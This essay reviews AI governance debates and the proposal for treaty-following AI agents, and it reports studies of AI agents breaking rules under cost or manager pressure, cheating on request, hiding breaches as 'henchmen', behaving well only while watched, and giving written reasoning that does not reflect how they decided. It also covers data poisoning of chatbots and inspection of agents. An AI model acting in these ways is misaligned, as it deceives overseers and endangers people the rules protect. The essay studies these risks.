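For autonomous weapons, the first step would be to identify which military powers oppose binding rules, and the second would be to list other forums that might take up the issue. An advocate could then ask whether a treaty outside the CCW would encourage progress within the CCW or give reluctant states an excuse to abandon it. The method is useful because it replaces a general debate about structure with questions about a particular case, but it doesn't identify who has the authority to steer. Rayón-Viña says that scholars still have to turn the framework into workable negotiating strategies for a deeply unequal world.

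### Is global governance still possible?

Many observers doubt that states will agree on much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* says that in 2025 the debate turned from global coherence to the reality of fragmentation, and warns that anyone expecting summits to produce global rules may wait a long time.

Maas raises this challenge himself in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*. He replies that the conditions for governing technology have often changed abruptly, sometimes in ways people had thought politically impossible, and could do so again. He adds that much of the book's advice also applies to domestic law, so it would still have some value if diplomacy failed.

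Maas (2019) draws three lessons from nuclear history, his main source of evidence, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* Established norms can slow the spread of a weapon. Organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. Many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents because they are complex, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The first two lessons are reasons for optimism about treaties, and the third is a reason to want limits on the systems themselves.

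In his 2024 slides, Maas uses the same history to argue for acting early. In the late 1940s states failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, and he writes that effective governance of nuclear weapons then took decades longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957, took about a decade to gain a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and got much stronger inspection powers only in 1997. A weak institution can grow, but forty years is a long time for someone who thinks that a failure to control advanced AI could leave no survivors.

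Not all the nuclear evidence supports restraint, either. A footnote in the book considers whether the Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had not, since Soviet scientists seem to have made their own breakthroughs. If so, American restraint alone would not have prevented the weapon. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that several nuclear treaties have since collapsed, and that some people consider the analogy a distraction from what is new about AI.

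Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is sceptical of designing institutions in advance. His example is the naval arms race that continued after the First World War despite its cost, and paused with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Maas also thinks political openings matter, so the two differ mainly over what to do before one appears. Preparation seems worthwhile if openings are short, because a government that starts designing a treaty during a crisis may copy an unsuitable model, though the naval case suggests a good design won't create the opening.

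Feasibility also depends on what a treaty tries to control. The slides distinguish physical things from software, and concentrated industries from dispersed ones. Factories that make advanced chips are large, few and hard to move, so inspectors could find them. Anyone can copy an open-source deepfake program, and no company controls who uses it. A treaty on the most advanced AI is therefore easier to enforce while developing such AI requires specialised hardware. Treaty-following AI could be another way to secure compliance.

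### The test in 2025 and 2026

Initiatives have multiplied since the 2020 paper proposed its test. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within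 a year* (2026).

There is little open conflict between these initiatives. The accord and the Paris Call both point towards outside scrutiny of AI companies. But this is weak evidence of harmony, because voluntary, loosely worded commitments seldom contradict each other. Conflict would be more likely if several bodies adopted binding rules.

Coordination is patchy. OpenAI and Anthropic take part in the accord and the Paris Call, so they could apply similar safety practices under each. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among the non-signatories. Natorski describes a similar pattern up to mid-2025, with many forums but only a few states continuously active in the most important ones. In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026), Tanner, Belle and colleagues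 report that participants in an expert dialogue saw a need for deliberate mapping and coordination.

The results are worst for filling gaps. The UN panel is a partial success, because the UN's advisory body recommended one in 2024 and member states created it within a year. But a scientific panel can only inform governments, and the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Guterres's request for a global framework suggests he thinks the existing bodies don't provide one. Six years after Cihon and colleagues named autonomous weapons as a growing failure of governance, states still have no binding rules specifically for these weapons.

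The regime complex is producing new forums quickly, but it is falling short on the most serious risks by the paper's own test. That strengthens the case for centralising governance of at least those risks, though it doesn't make a central body easier to create. Cihon and colleagues warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, and that a new institution would then only add to the dispute. A central body would need the United States as a member, but the United States stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks after reaching its own accord with AI companies.

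## Could AI agents be built to obey treaties?

If the United States and its rivals signed an AI treaty, each would need some assurance that the others were keeping it. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose building that assurance into AI agents, systems that take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out on their own. A treaty-following agent would obey the government that deploys it, except where that would breach a designated treaty. The paper calls that treaty and the institutions around it an AI-guiding treaty.

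### Three obstacles to an AI treaty

Monitoring is one obstacle. To check how a rival uses its agents, a state would want to see the agents' instructions and activity, but revealing these could compromise the rival's security.

Promises to share AI's benefits are also hard to trust. A leading state might offer other countries a share of its future gains if they agree not to race. But its lead could grow so large that nobody could force it to keep its promise, so the other countries have reason to doubt the offer from the start.

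The third obstacle is that agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty or break it, with or without orders. Legal scholars use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal (the person or body it acts for) but indifferent to the law. If a henchman broke a treaty to help its government, other states could not tell whether an official had ordered the breach, and they might assume that one had. Even a government that meant to comply would struggle to prove its intent.

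Human officials break treaties too, but some refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press, and many fear sanctions, prosecution or the end of their careers. An AI henchman would have little reason to hold back and might be better at hiding what it did. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

### Where the idea comes from

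The proposal adapts an idea for domestic law from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Supporters of the idea prefer law to a company's own list of values because legislatures give laws democratic legitimacy and courts can settle disputes about what laws mean.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) think the case for building AI agents to obey the law is strongest in government, because officials are often immune from lawsuits and an AI agent does not fear prison. They want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power.

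O'Keefe had already applied the idea to agreements between rivals in a blog post, *Law-Following AI 3*. In the post's example, two companies consider splitting the profits from advanced AI so that neither has to rush. One fears that the other's agent will secretly earn money and send it to shareholders, where the partner could not claim it. O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only law-following agents and let a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, examine them.

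A reader of that post asked whose law an agent should follow when countries' laws differ, and whether it should follow an unjust law. Designating one treaty settles the first question for the states that sign it, but not the second, because governments can agree on unjust treaties too.

### From the text to a refusal

States would first negotiate the text, which could be far more detailed than an ordinary treaty because an agent can search a long document quickly. It might contain separate rules for individual military bases or submarine cables, for example. Each state would then configure its agents to treat the text as a limit on the goals they accept and the methods they use. The states would give one another evidence that they had done this, and keep providing it as they replaced their models.

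Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch a simple version for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, the agent would:

1. look for ways in which the goal or the plan might breach the treaty;
2. find the relevant provision and work out what it could plausibly mean;
3. consult other international law or the rulings of a treaty tribunal if the text is unclear;
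4. estimate how likely a breach is, and compare this with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows;
5. proceed if the risk is acceptable, or refuse and look for a lawful alternative.

Suppose two rivals sign a treaty banning cyberattacks on each other's civilian power grids. A commander orders an agent to disable a naval base, and the agent finds that the easiest way is to shut down a substation that also supplies a nearby town. It must decide whether a shared substation is part of the "civilian" grid. If the treaty doesn't define the word, the agent could consider the treaty's purpose, the records of the negotiations or a tribunal's rulings on similar sites. If it concludes that shutting down the substation is too likely to breach the treaty, it refuses and might suggest jamming the base's communications instead.

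The rival gains little from this unless it can check in advance that the agent would refuse, because it could not tell from a blackout whether an AI agent had caused it, or whose agent it was. Inspectors could confirm that the model in use matches a version both states had tested by comparing their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audited a sample of their legal judgments. Neither check would necessarily expose every order a government gives, so monitoring could be less intrusive.

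Building AI agents to obey treaties could not remove the need for monitoring. A government could run an unrestricted agent in a hidden data centre, or route an attack through a nominally private group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states, which are best able to do either, as the main threat to such agreements. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that large data centres are hard to hide, since they use a lot of power and rivals can spy on them. That should help against widespread cheating, but a single forbidden cyberattack might need few computers.

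### Who answers for the agent?

If an agent did attack the grid, its victims would want to hold a state responsible. But the law of state responsibility was developed for human officials, and it is unclear whether an autonomous agent's acts count as acts of the state. States must also take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries, but that duty would not cover every breach of a treaty. The agent could even use this uncertainty as a loophole, reasoning that the treaty doesn't restrict it because it never signed the treaty and is not part of any state.

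One solution would be to make agents legal persons. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject international personhood as unnecessary and politically unlikely, given that even companies generally lack it. It could also defeat the purpose of the treaty, because the agent, as a separate legal person, would stand between the victim and the government that deployed it. Personhood under domestic law is more feasible, and some countries have granted it to ships and temples, but extending it to agents would require potentially contentious changes to national law.

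They prefer to attribute the agent's acts directly to the deploying state. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility that courts widely accept as a statement of customary law. An agent could count as part of the state because it depends completely on the state's computing resources. The state could also be responsible if it instructs or effectively controls the agent, or if it adopts the agent's conduct as its own. These rules generally don't depend on intent, so a government could not escape responsibility just by showing that it didn't want the breach.

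One difficulty is that, according to the Commission's own commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that people will usually have deployed, configured or instructed the agent. They also have to explain how a state can effectively control an agent that might ignore the law, and they point out that the state can cut off the agent's computing power. That argument is weak if the agent acts faster than anyone can stop it. They also recommend a treaty clause that makes each state responsible for its agents, which would avoid relying on either argument.

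### Two ways to interpret a treaty

An agent could interpret treaties using the standard rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can consult the negotiating records. The Convention doesn't require the interpreter to be human, and the agent's reading would guide only its own behaviour.

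Some of this material is hard to find or easy to fake. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. A state could similarly spread false accounts of how governments apply a treaty. A state's lawyers might also want its agents to choose any defensible reading that favours it, so two rivals' agents could follow the same text and behave differently.

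The alternative is to write special rules into the treaty, which the Vienna Convention permits. The parties could define terms such as "self-replication", restrict agents to authenticated records and set up a tribunal with the final say. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, such as the shared substation, before an agent faced one. Its rulings could drift from what the parties intended, and some states might then withdraw.

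Special rules seem better suited to rivals, because they leave less to the agent's judgment and keep humans in charge of hard cases. But they require more agreement in advance. Governments that could not agree to start formal negotiations on autonomous weapons would find it very hard to write a detailed code for their military agents.

### Can models reason about international law?

Maas and Olasunkanmi offer some encouraging evidence. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious contest in which law students argue a fictional international case. The judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation and clarity.

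Experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis are more troubling. They asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they think the law requires it. The models described the correct method for identifying such rules and gave plausible answers. But further questioning showed that they had not used the method, and had relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence of what states do and believe.

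An inspector therefore can't assume that an agent's written reasons show how it reached its decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states might not need to know, because they could test an agent on many cases until they were satisfied with its conclusions, much as people trust a consistent judge without being able to read the judge's mind. Such testing is reasonable for routine questions, but a military crisis is likely to raise questions on which nobody has tested the agent.

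### Do agents follow rules they can read?

An agent can understand a rule and still break it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reports an experiment that tested eight models with 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of war. Most models refused more than 90% of the time. But the requests were openly unlawful, and an unlawful order in a real operation may be less obvious.

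Agents did worse in experiments that gave them an ordinary job and a reason to break the rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy printer toner under an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve complied every time. When the researchers added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely, five models still complied every time, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34% of the time. Pressure from managers also caused many violations.

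This matters for treaties because they often specify what happens after a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi want an agent to check whether an action is lawful, not weigh the consequences of a violation for its government. Some of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. But in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so an inspector monitoring that reasoning might have caught many of them.

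People break rules too, but they may respond better to a reminder. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked AI agents and people to choose pictures for commercial projects from a collection that always included suitable lawful ones. Under neutral instructions, both chose copyrighted pictures at similar rates. When the researchers told both to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to break the rule.

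Agents also need the right facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models that had an organisation's general rules but lacked details needed to apply them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, broke the rules in 51 of 60 risky cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15. This suggests that a commander who wanted to attack the substation could defeat a treaty-following agent simply by not telling it that the substation supplies a town. The agent might then carry out a forbidden order even if it interpreted the treaty correctly.

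Relying on past rulings also has risks. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 small models and found that one correct earlier decision could lead a model to break a rule in the next case. This is a reason for caution about Maas and Olasunkanmi's suggestion that agents could save effort by consulting stored reasoning from similar situations.

These studies don't test the full proposal. Most of the agents received their rules as instructions, whereas a state could also train its agents to follow a treaty. Many of the models were also small or are now outdated, and more capable models may understand treaties much better. But Okamoto and colleagues found that benchmark scores did not predict compliance, so a state could not assume that a rival's most advanced model was also its most compliant.

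A second model can help an agent follow rules. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) added one that checked an airline's customer service agent against company policy. This raised the share of tasks the agent completed successfully in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. That gain is worthwhile for an airline, but a state that relied solely on agents obeying a treaty to protect its power grid would need far greater reliability.

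### What critics say

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that a language model's reasoning about a treaty doesn't really constrain what the model does. They call such reasoning "merely advanced prompt engineering" and would use fixed access controls instead. For example, an agent with no connection to the power grid can't attack the grid, whatever the agent concludes about the law.

They are right that a state should use such controls wherever it can. But software permissions can't determine whether the shared substation is civilian. Someone must interpret the treaty before setting them, and an agent in unfamiliar networks will meet cases nobody listed. A sensible design would put firm barriers around the most dangerous actions and use legal reasoning for the rest. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not claim written reasoning is the best or most robust method, and they say current agents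 are probably too unreliable for direct use.

Hernandez Delgado's main worry is "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law while it is being watched and breaks it later. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that researchers haven't solved this problem. It is especially serious for a treaty, because a rival's confidence would rest largely on tests. Hernandez Delgado recommends continuous monitoring, which would help but would bring back some of the intrusion the proposal is meant to avoid.

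Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may find loopholes, but one that follows the spirit needs the kind of moral and social judgment that law-following was supposed to make unnecessary. A tribunal and a clear statement of the treaty's purpose would reduce the judgment the agent needs but not eliminate it.

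More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026), which Maas co-wrote, records several objections. Some participants feared that giving AI agents legal duties would draw attention away from the agents' developers. Others feared that giving agents duties without any rights would be unfair or unworkable. Treaty-following AI largely avoids both problems because the duties stay with the state.

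The workshop's concern about perfect enforcement is harder to answer. People often dislike strict enforcement even of laws they support, and governments value room for interpretation in their treaties. Rivals could specify how much legal risk an agent may take, but they would have to agree on the level. The report's discussion of autonomous weapons shows why the level matters. A weapon with permissive rules may kill civilians, while one that is too cautious may refuse to attack a lawful target and leave its own side's soldiers in danger. A commander who expects such refusals has a reason to remove the restrictions in wartime.

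Rules written for people may also fit agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Maas and Olasunkanmi partly avoid this problem by focusing on new treaties written for AI. They identify a related problem, which is that a team of agents could carry out an unlawful operation even though each agent judges its own task lawful. For example, one agent might map the power grid, another obtain passwords and a third switch off the substation.

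### Agents outside the government

The proposal covers agents deployed by states and mostly leaves out those deployed by companies and other private actors. This is a large gap, because a government could ask a contractor to do what its own agents would refuse to do.

Maas and Olasunkanmi briefly suggest some remedies. A treaty could require its parties to regulate private agents at home, or make each state responsible for every agent that operates from its territory. States could also use treaty-following agents to police private ones, and AI companies could adopt common rules for their agents without waiting for a treaty. Strict state responsibility for private agents would do the most to close the gap, but many governments would probably resist being liable for systems they neither own nor fully control.

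### Does this reverse Maas's doubts of 2019?

Maas had doubts about an "automated international law" but left room for AI to help with enforcement. Treaty-following AI, a form of legal displacement, would go well beyond helping human inspectors, because the agent would interpret the treaty itself and block an order from its own government that violated it.

Maas has become more optimistic about the technology, with good reason. Earlier researchers tried to translate legal rules into code by hand, which worked poorly for vague or complex law. Language models learn from large amounts of text and can work with a treaty as its drafters wrote it. The new proposal also goes beyond the conditions he set when discussing his book, since limits on military agents are highly contested and raise problems of secrecy and data poisoning.

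His political doubts still apply. Treaty-following AI could help two governments that want a deal but don't trust each other. It offers much less when a powerful state doesn't want limits, as in the autonomous weapons talks.
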